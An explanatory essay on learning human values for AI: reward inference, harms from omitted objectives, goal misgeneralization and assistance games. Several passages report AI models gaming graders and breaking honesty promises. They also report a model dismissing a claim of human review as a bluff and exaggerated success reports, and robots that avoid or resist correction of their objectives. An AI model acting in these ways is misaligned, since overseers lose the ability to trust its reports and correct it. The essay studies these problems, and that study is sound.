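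Skalse and Abate prove that, under the noisy-choice model, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it was learned, but that nothing guarantees the reward will work in an environment where actions have different effects. Rawat and Rust worry about a self-driving car that learns its reward in a city and then has to drive in the countryside.

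Extra assumptions or evidence can narrow the range of rewards that fit the behaviour. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every situation. One study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, set the value of quitting to zero. If that value is wrong, the inferred reward is wrong too, even though it still fits the data. Observing the same person in two environments that work differently enough can also determine the reward up to a constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds assumptions about the structure of the reward, such as that only a few situations carry any reward.

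Other researchers have set an easier goal than recovering the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents who respond to one another and looks for a reward that leads to roughly the same responses as the true one. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies cannot always find even such a reward.

The approach has also had successes. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. A system that had learned to imitate failed completely, but one that had learned a reward developed a new way to crawl. It used a method designed to separate the reward from the workings of the environment. The proof behind that method holds only if the environment involves no chance and the reward depends only on the situation, and much of ordinary life doesn't meet those conditions.

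### Goals and biases

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described a person as a reward function paired with a "planner" that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts.

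They first proved that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Their one-line proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. They then used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible. Collecting more data doesn't help, because they had already assumed that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Watching the person in many other environments helps with the ambiguity in the previous section, but it may not help here.

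When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A program that produces a pair fitting the behaviour needs only one more short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", to produce the behaviour itself, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But several absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that just does what the person does. Another combines a perfect maximizer of immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, which implies that a person who trips on the stairs wanted to trip.

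Even if someone found a way to exclude these absurd pairs, the true pair would still have a twin, which reverses the sign of the reward and has a planner that reverses it back. The twin predicts the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. The bottom two rows of the cake table are twins of this kind.

How simple a program is depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair takes one character, but only if they already knew the true pair. The result about the twin requires only a language in which negation is short to write, which is hard to object to. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with findings about bias. For example, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods,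 and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of someone's goals would have to get thousands of such details right. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about that, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers.

A shopkeeper who maximizes profit and one who "anti-optimizes" negative profit run their shops in the same way, so a commenter under Shah's post doubted that the twins differ at all. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the shopkeepers do, but it matters for the learn-then-maximize design, which keeps the reward and replaces the planner with a perfect optimizer. That optimizer would get rich if given the first shopkeeper's reward and go bankrupt if given the second's.

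Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still wide open. Machine learning researchers normally judge a model by its predictions, but the table already predicts perfectly, so better prediction can't show which of the person's actions are mistakes. A machine that only has to match people can mostly ignore the question, since it could serve cake 73% of the time without ever estimating β. Shah doubts that developers would settle for matching people, because whoever surpassed them would have a commercial advantage.

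### Adding what behaviour leaves out

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and that a machine would need such "normative assumptions" too. The simplest such assumption is that β is positive.

Researchers can add more detailed assumptions from psychology. For example, many people are much more impatient about today than about next month, and a system given the exact form of this bias can allow for it. The assumed bias has to be correct, though. A model of noisy choice allows for occasional slips, but if someone makes the same mistake every day, the system will infer that they want the result. Skalse and Abate report a 2021 experimental study in which a wrong model of human bias led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model led to smaller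 ones.

Their own theorems are less encouraging. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are nearly unrelated. If the algorithm's discount factor or its model of what actions lead to is even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible under any of the standard behavioural models. They found this surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical reward comes out this badly, and they are consistent with the 2021 experiments. But the worst case matters more to someone who plans to stop correcting the reward function.

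Another approach is to measure people's biases on tasks where the goal is obvious. Suppose the cake eater plays a game for points and picks the option worth one more point 88% of the time. By the same formula, β is 2, so cake is worth 0.5 more than salad. Economists have done something similar with professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. Knowing the goal let them estimate what the players believed about their own serves, and they argue that the players serve less well than they could because those beliefs are wrong. But biases measured on one task may not carry over to another, since the same person may choose much less reliably between cake and salad than between point values. Shah and colleagues also ran into serious practical problems in 2019 when they tried to learn the biases and the reward in separate steps.

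The system must also separate a person's beliefs from their goals. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he thinks it is tuna. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this distinction to people who judge an AI's work. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system with an accurate model of what they believed can attribute the praise to grasping. Lang and Forré assume such a model is given and prove that feedback then reveals the person's values up to an ambiguity that the paper describes exactly. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what they see cover enough of the possible combinations of features. Lang and Forré also study looser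 models, since nobody can list everything a real evaluator has in mind.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The remaining reply is to learn less about what people want. Christiano contrasts ambitious value learning with narrow value learning, which aims to learn only what people want in a particular task or as a step towards something else. Google Maps has to model how drivers weigh hills against traffic, but not what they want out of life. Mistakes matter less in a narrow task, because people are often competent at it and the machine has few ways to do something strange. If a route is bad, drivers notice and take another. Most of IRL's successes have been in narrow tasks.

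However, narrow learning does not produce a function fit for the handover. De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about far more than they will ever act on. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had the chance to show it, so no record of his behaviour would contain that fact. The more an AI can affect, the more such cases it has to get right. He thinks these cases are easier than they look, because people value most things for the sake of other things. An AI that has learned that he values his health and that scorpions can harm it can infer that he doesn't want one in his bedroom.

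This requires a system that represents why people want things, which a plain list of utilities does not. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, and asks whether an AI should help them smoke. The AI can't determine the answer from the person's behaviour, however much of it it has seen, so the designers have to decide.

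## The second stage: an optimizer that accepts any objective

The second stage of a learn-then-maximize design is an optimizer that pursues whatever objective it receives. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains how AI researchers came to rely on such optimizers. Hardly anyone can write a program by hand that reliably steers a robot through a cluttered room, and most possible programs do nothing interesting with real camera images. So researchers found it easier to specify a goal and let a general-purpose algorithm work out the actions. He compares these algorithms to compilers, which turn any valid program into machine instructions, whatever its purpose.

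Even if an optimizer like this worked perfectly, the result would depend on the objective, and a function inferred from a limited record of behaviour will almost certainly miss something that people care about.

### The cost of an omission

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the harm that results when a robot's objective omits things a person values. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each. A shared constraint, like a budget, prevents the person from having unlimited amounts of everything, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes its objective.

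If this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Until then, the robot can reduce a missing attribute a little further and use the freed resources for an attribute in the objective. This may be tolerable if the minimums are high.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will end up below a given level of utility, however low. The first is that the set of possible states of the world at or above that level is compact, which here means roughly that no attribute can grow or shrink forever without the world becoming either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that an attribute missing from the robot's objective can fall far enough.

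The proof starts from the good-enough state that scores highest on the robot's objective. From there, the robot can raise its score by slightly reducing an attribute the objective omits and increasing one it includes. The new state scores higher than every good-enough state, so it cannot be good enough. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the good-enough states, whichever attributes the designer included and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

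The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It is met if each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last, the attributes contribute to utility and use up resources independently, and the resources needed to increase an attribute never fall close to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they can include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

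### Ten free hours

A smaller example shows how the damage builds up. An app plans ten free hours a week for someone who values exercise and time with friends. If the person spends a hours on exercise and b hours with friends, so that a + b = 10, the true value of the week is ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly as a number grows and falls without limit as the number approaches zero. The app learned its objective from a fitness tracker, which records only exercise, so it scores the week as ln a.

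| Exercise (a) | Friends (b) | Learned score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9.9 hours | 6 minutes | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 hours | 4 seconds | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The flawed objective works well as exercise rises from two hours to five, and anyone checking the app during that period would conclude that it had learned the right thing. Most of the harm comes at the end. Between the last two rows, the app moves just under six minutes from friends to exercise, which raises its score by 0.01 and lowers the true value by 4.6. The harm also depends on how low time with friends can go. If the person had a standing one-hour dinner that the app could not cancel, the worst possible week would be worth ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20, which is disappointing but not disastrous.

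Hadfield-Menell suggests that this may be part of why optimization tends to go well in the short term. People design objectives that represent their wishes fairly well in circumstances close to the present, and the objectives fail once the world has changed enough. The theorem shows what eventually happens with a robot that never stops. It doesn't establish how much change is too much, so it is a poor guide to how much a particular system can safely do.

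Collecting more data would not help the app, because a fitness tracker never records friends. Hadfield-Menell found the same problem in simulations of a robot that learned from a person's imperfect orders and could override them. When he gave the robot irrelevant features, it learned slowly but eventually did better than if it had obeyed every order. When he left out features that mattered to the person, it kept wrongly overriding orders no matter how long it watched. He concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

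### Revising the objective along the way

As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new objective, keep the old one or switch the robot off. The new objective can be as incomplete as the first. It only has to cover the attributes that matter most at the time, measured by what they call an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility the person gains per unit of resource spent on it.

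In the example, the sensitivity of exercise is 1/a and that of time with friends is 1/b. At two and eight hours these are 0.5 and 0.125, so the person tells the app to increase exercise. The app moves one hour and the true value rises from 2.77 to 3.04. Exercise is still more sensitive, so the person keeps the objective, and the next two moves bring the value to 3.18 and then 3.22. At five hours each, the sensitivities are equal and the person stops the app. If it continued to six hours of exercise and four with friends, the value would drop back to 3.18, friends would become the more sensitive attribute, and the person would switch the objective to b. The person only has to know which of the two they would rather have more of that week, and nobody has to write down ln a + ln b.

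Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind always improve matters until the most important attributes are equally sensitive, but the proof assumes that the robot is efficient and that it is slow compared with the person. An efficient robot gives whatever it takes from one attribute to the attributes in its objective. A wasteful one could remove most of the person's time with friends to add one second of exercise, and the person could guarantee nothing better than switching it off immediately. The robot must be slow so that the person can revise the objective in time. If the app goes from two hours of exercise to 9.9 before anyone looks at the calendar, the chance to revise comes too late.

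They also assume that the robot does not interfere with the revisions. This is a large assumption because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001, a robot that maximizes its current objective generally has a reason to prevent changes to that objective. The theorem is good evidence that people should be able to revise an objective, but it does not show how to build a powerful optimizer that lets them.

Another remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. Any gain in the score is then a real gain. But in the example, the app could do nothing, because every extra hour of exercise has to come from time with friends. It is also hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The two remedies work better together. If the person always names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot shifts resources between those two while leaving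 the rest alone, the process approaches the best possible state.

### Other ways for a fixed objective to fail

An objective can include everything that matters and still go wrong if it confuses means with ends, as when Miriam's machine concluded that she enjoyed being vaccinated. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slight confusion can have severe consequences. Suppose a robot earns 100 each time it reaches a goal but then needs 1,000 steps before it can try again, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If the learned function also mistakenly gives a reward of 1 per step for waiting at a place on the way, the optimizer will wait there forever. The reward for reaching the goal is still a hundred times the reward for a step of waiting, so a designer who compared the two would see nothing wrong.

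Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They compare two humanoid robots. One runs on a random, untrained network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random reward function, so it rearranges the world, perhaps beyond recognition. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a designer would have to supply more information about people's preferences than is practical to avoid catastrophe, whether through code or training data.

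They find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as the app did well if it stopped at five hours. Their result covers objectives that depend only on outcomes, so it does not apply to a system that learns to imitate what people do, whose objective depends on the actions themselves.

Both theorems define the agent as something that maximizes the objective it receives. They apply to an AI system only if it fits that definition, which modern training does not guarantee.

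### A training signal is not yet a goal

The learn-then-maximize picture translates naturally into machine learning. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about an essay by the researcher Alex Turner, describes this version as a common strategy. Developers capture what they want in a loss function (a score that training tries to lower), train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that objective. The final step would turn the trained network into the optimizer that the theorems describe. Turner argued that every step involves either an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

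What training actually does to a network is more modest. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the network chooses an action, the reward function scores the result, and the algorithm changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

change in weights = η · R · ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability the network gave the action it took, ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, R is the reward, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large reward moves the weights further and so makes the action much more likely in similar situations. But the update does not store the reward function in the network, and the network need not receive the reward as an input. After training, the developers could delete the reward function and the network would behave as before.

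Two different things could therefore count as the optimizer, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished them in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The learning algorithm, which they call the base optimizer, searches through possible weights for ones that score well. It accepts any objective, since an engineer can replace the reward function and run it again. The network it produces may or may not search for anything. They call the network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans for ones that score well by some standard of its own, which may differ from the reward. They also warn that a system is not an optimizer merely because its behaviour maximizes something, as with the robot that only copied the walker's umbrella habit.

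Turner took this further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagined a robot whose reward button is pressed whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens whatever computations led it to recognize rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened thoughts about the button. If it cares about clean rooms, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would change what it cares about.

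Turner argued that selecting networks for high reward need not produce networks that want reward, contrary to a common reply. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, he said, yet people mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training selects equally for reaching red objects.

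This answer refutes the claim that reward must become the goal, but it does not show that reward rarely will. Turner limited his argument to methods like the one in the formula above, said he held some of his views weakly, and noted that he had not worked out what changes when training starts from a language model.

The argument also offers limited protection against a bad objective. If developers trained the planning app with the reward ln a, each round of training would make schedules with more exercise more likely. Enough rounds would bring the app close to 9.9 hours even if it contained nothing like a score, because the learning algorithm would do the maximizing. Later experiments with language models measured this effect.

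### Running past the coin

Many policies can earn the same reward in training, just as many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in inference. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing, so the reward function was exactly right. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin.

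This is called goal misgeneralization. An agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the designers rewarded. No improvement in the inference stage could have prevented it, because the agents were already trained on the correct objective. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a partial fix. When they trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues also found that the problem shrank as they placed the coin at random more often. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they already suspected which two goals the agent might be confusing. Designers of a general assistant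 would have to guess which of the many coincidences in its training had shaped it.

The word "goal" may overstate what the agents learned, since they may have had only a strong habit of moving right. The experiment can't distinguish that habit from a plan to reach the far wall, but either one shows that training on a correct objective doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn that objective.

### Programs that search for a high score

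Some systems do have a place for an objective. A route planner that compares journeys by time will compare them by cost once someone changes the formula, with no new training. Value iteration, a classic method in reinforcement learning, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. A huge reward in one situation spreads through the table until the program heads towards it from far away. Turner accepts that reward is the target in cases like this and in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, but he doubts that they resemble real AI systems, which can't try every action in every situation.

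The exception is larger than that suggests, because developers can add a search to a trained network. A language model can write a hundred answers to a question, and a separate reward model can pick the one with the highest score. The language model may not be optimizing for the score, but the combined system selects for it, and will select for something else if a developer swaps the reward model. The theorem about omissions applies fairly directly to this system, although the system can only choose among the answers it has, so a hundred tries will usually find less extreme schedules than a million.

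AlphaGo lies somewhere between these cases. It searches through possible moves, but it evaluates most positions with a network that learned from earlier games to estimate each side's chance of winning. An engineer could make it play to lose by reversing the sign of the network's estimates, but would have to train a new network to make it form attractive patterns on the board.

### Networks that aim at the grader

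Direct evidence now also shows that reinforcement learning can make a language model pursue reward. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were graded or monitored as training for capabilities went on. This reasoning does not prove that the grader determines what the model does, so a later experiment tested this by changing a model's beliefs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. They used documents because a model might recognize a statement in its instructions as a test. They made the grader and the leadership favor different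 things because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may reasonably conclude that users want it too. They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to satisfy the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to satisfy.

They then tested versions of o3 from a capabilities training run, before any safety training, on a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

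| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also tended to favor the grader over other authorities more as training went on, while its choices between two other authorities changed much less. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

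The late version of o3 is the closest example here of an optimizer that accepts any objective. When the researchers changed its belief about what scores well, its behaviour changed to match. But a designer could not use it as the second stage of a learn-then-maximize system, because it pursues what it believes the grader rewards. As Højmark and colleagues point out, such a model has nothing to aim at when it believes there is no grader, and when the grader is careless it will prefer what looks right to what is right.

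These results don't quite contradict Turner. His test for a reward optimizer is whether it would choose reward without the task over the task without reward, and the model that broke its promise did finish the task. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) comes closer to his test. The model is told to give one kind of number, but a hint indicates that another kind will earn the reward. As its capabilities training continued, o3 increasingly followed the hint, even when the hint was in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. It sometimes did so after being told that people would review its reasoning, a claim it dismissed as a bluff. The finished o3, which had received safety training, followed the hint less often.

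Turner also originally argued that an AI would develop other motives before it could think about reward. Language models weaken this argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped the argument and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training will not make the reward signal itself a model's main aim.

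Researchers disagree about how much of models' misbehaviour in everyday use comes from pursuing reward. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026) distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes trained in by reward. Its author finds it easy to make Claude Opus understand that a user dislikes exaggerated reports of success, but almost impossible to make it stop producing them. A model trying to please its judge should adapt to that information, so this looks more like a reflex. A critic cited the experiment on o3 in reply. The author accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thought that this depends on the setting and that the habits seen in ordinary use are mostly reflexes.

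Whether training has produced a reflex or a model that pursues reward matters to anyone who wants to correct the objective later. A reflex will persist after the objective changes, until further training removes it. A model that pursues reward may change its behaviour at once, but perhaps only where it expects to be graded. It may also be pursuing approval as a means to some other aim, such as avoiding modification, and researchers cannot yet reliably distinguish such a model from one that pursues approval for its own sake.

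## Agents that go on learning while they act

A system can keep revising its estimate of the objective for as long as it runs and still act on each estimate as if it were final. Christiano gave an example in an essay on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. A robot has to deliver an item from a store and does not know whether the user wants it at home or at the office. Based on its observations so far, it assigns a probability of 60% to home and 40% to the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour and takes the action that maximizes it, so it sets off for the user's home.

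One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the robot is going to the wrong place, the user will see it and say so, and the robot will change course. A sensible robot would choose that route, but this one judges both routes by its current best guess that home is right. If it avoids the user, it expects to deliver to the home and score 1. If it meets the user, there is a 40% chance that it will end up at the office, which scores 0 under its current guess, so it expects 0.6. It will therefore give up as much as 0.4 of its score, for instance by taking a long detour, to avoid correction.

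The obvious fixes don't help. A robot that ignores feedback will keep heading to the house however much the user protests, and it will still take the detour if the user might switch it off. A robot that fails to foresee changes in its own estimate has no reason to avoid the user, but no reason to look for the user either. Christiano notes that in other cases it might go in circles forever.

Uncertainty about the objective is not enough to make a machine accept correction. Suppose the robot no longer ignores the 40% and instead weights both possibilities by their current probabilities, so that delivering to the home is worth 0.6 and delivering to the office is worth 0.4. If it avoids the user, it scores 0.6. If it meets the user, it will go home with probability 0.6 and to the office with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Avoiding the user still scores higher, though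 now by only 0.08.

### Evidence that has not arrived yet

Christiano gives two remedies. One builds on the value learner that Daniel Dewey defined in *Learning What to Value* (2011). In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action a with the highest value of:

V(a) = Σ_h P₁(h | past, a) · Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a history of everything the agent does and observes, from its start to some final moment. P₁(h | past, a) is the probability of h, given what has happened so far and the action a. This probability takes into account the agent's predictions of its own later choices. U is a candidate utility function, and U(h) is how good h is according to U. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right candidate, given all the evidence in h.

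The h in P₂(U | h) matters because it includes observations that the agent has not made yet. With P₂(U | past) instead, the formula would describe the robot that scored 0.52 for meeting the user. With h, the formula scores each possible future by what the robot would know about the user's wishes in that future. If the robot avoids the user, it learns nothing more, delivers to the home and scores 0.6. If it meets the user, it has a 60% chance of learning that home is right and a 40% chance of learning that the office is right. It delivers to the right place in both cases and scores 1.

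| What the robot maximizes | Avoids the user | Meets the user | What it will pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its current best guess | 1 | 0.6 | Up to 0.4 to avoid correction |
| An average weighted by its current probabilities | 0.6 | 0.52 | Up to 0.08 to avoid correction |
| Dewey's formula | 0.6 | 1 | Up to 0.4 to be corrected |

This robot values its user's answer the way it would value a traffic report, as information that helps it choose what to do. Nobody had to program it to be curious or to respect its user.

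But the inner sum gives a single number for each history, so Dewey's agent is also an ordinary maximizer with a fixed utility function over histories. The designers never declare the user's wishes known, but they do fix P₂, the rule for what counts as evidence about those wishes. Dewey openly said that his agents can learn any utility function provided that someone tells them what would be evidence for it. The designers now hand over the learning rule instead of the objective, and nothing in the formula can correct that rule.

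An approximation can also bring back the original problem. No real machine can sum over all possible histories, so suppose a robot uses only the evidence it expects to receive in the next ten minutes. It will welcome a correction five minutes from now, but it will treat a correction an hour from now the way the second robot in the table does.

Christiano's other remedy is for the robot to learn what people think of its methods as well as its results. If someone asked the user whether the robot should take a detour to avoid being corrected, the user would obviously say no, and the robot can learn to predict that. It then learns something closer to a set of robust instructions than to human values, since the user has no fundamental interest in the robot's route. Christiano found Dewey's approach more intuitively attractive, but philosophically subtle when a robot can't calculate the probabilities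 exactly. He considered preferences about methods less principled but much easier to use in a machine with limited memory and computing power. They made him considerably more optimistic about controlling AI.

### A game with one shared reward

In Dewey's formula the user is a source of evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the user a second player, who can choose what evidence to give. In such games, which researchers now usually call assistance games, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes θ at the start, but both players know the prior probability of each value of θ. They then act step by step, watching each other, and try to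 maximize the total reward.

The robot's goal is to maximize the human's reward, whatever that reward turns out to be, so it won't acquire the goal of getting coffee for itself. Because the two players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn and ask questions, even though the reward function has no terms for these activities. An earlier model of assistance, described by Fern and colleagues in 2014, treated the human as part of the environment, so it could not represent the human's reason to teach.

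Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent that can't see everything relevant and has to plan using probabilities. In at least one best pair, the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history. Games in which several players each hold private observations are far harder to solve, because every player's history matters. The result is useful, but POMDPs are still hard to solve. The proof also assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies in advance, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that nobody can program a person to follow a strategy.

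### Why an expert is not the best teacher

The learn-then-maximize design is a special case of this game. The human and the robot take turns acting in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase and gets no more information about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that during deployment the robot should maximize reward for the average θ, as the umbrella robot could when it had no chance to ask. If the human demonstrates the task like an expert working alone, the robot's best strategy is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning followed by maximization.

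However, the human can do better than demonstrate like an expert. In one example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that θ is below one half, estimate it as 0.25, the average of that range, and make 90 staples. If the human made one of each instead, the robot would conclude that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each.

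| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92 × (1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Making one of each in this range is the human's best choice even when the robot assumes it is watching such an expert, so anyone who understands the robot has a reason to violate that assumption.

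Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this with a simulated robot on a grid where some places were more rewarding than others. The expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where the maximum was. An instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features, instructive demonstrations left the robot with a better estimate of the reward and better behaviour afterward. An algorithm that knew how the robot learned played the human in these tests, so they show how much good teaching can achieve but don't measure how well people teach.

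Collecting all the feedback first has another disadvantage. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that before training begins, people are most uncertain about what information would help the agent. Someone who has watched a robot confuse two drawers, for example, knows what to show it next.

### One policy instead of two phases

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues formally compared assistance with the two-stage design. Reward learning keeps inference and maximization in separate parts of the system. In assistance, the reward is a hidden fact about an environment that includes the human, and a single policy infers and maximizes it as needed. If the robot has to ask all its questions before it acts, an assistance problem is equivalent to reward learning with questions. The two-stage design is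 therefore assistance with an extra restriction. With a correct model of the human and unlimited computing power, removing that restriction can't make the best policy worse.

An agent that learns while it acts can do things that a two-phase agent can't. In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the person wants, and can't ask yet. An assisting robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling later. A two-phase robot can't start cooking until it has finished learning. The assisting robot can also save a question until the answer matters. It asks how the person likes to dispose of wormy apples only if it finds a worm, while the two-phase robot has to ask about every such possibility in advance. Finally, the assisting robot can learn from what the person does in the kitchen while both are working. All three behaviours depend on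 the robot planning for evidence that it doesn't have yet, as Dewey's formula requires.

In an assistance game, though, the robot can still learn first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might be for the human to transmit θ to the robot immediately, and then for both to run a normal reinforcement learning algorithm. This would be the best strategy if the human knew θ exactly and could communicate it easily. The case for continued learning therefore depends on how hard θ is to communicate and on whether people know what they want. In the standard game, the human knows θ, and θ never changes.

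As an intern in 2017, Lawrence Chan worked with Hadfield-Menell on a version without that first assumption. He describes it in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. People often can't tell whether they like durian or cilantro until they try it. In Chan's model, the human likewise learns how good the options are only by experiencing them, so nobody could transmit θ at the start. The robot watches and chooses what the human gets. The project showed that a robot that ignores the human's learning can do lasting harm, because it may settle on an option before the person has tried enough of the others to know what they like.

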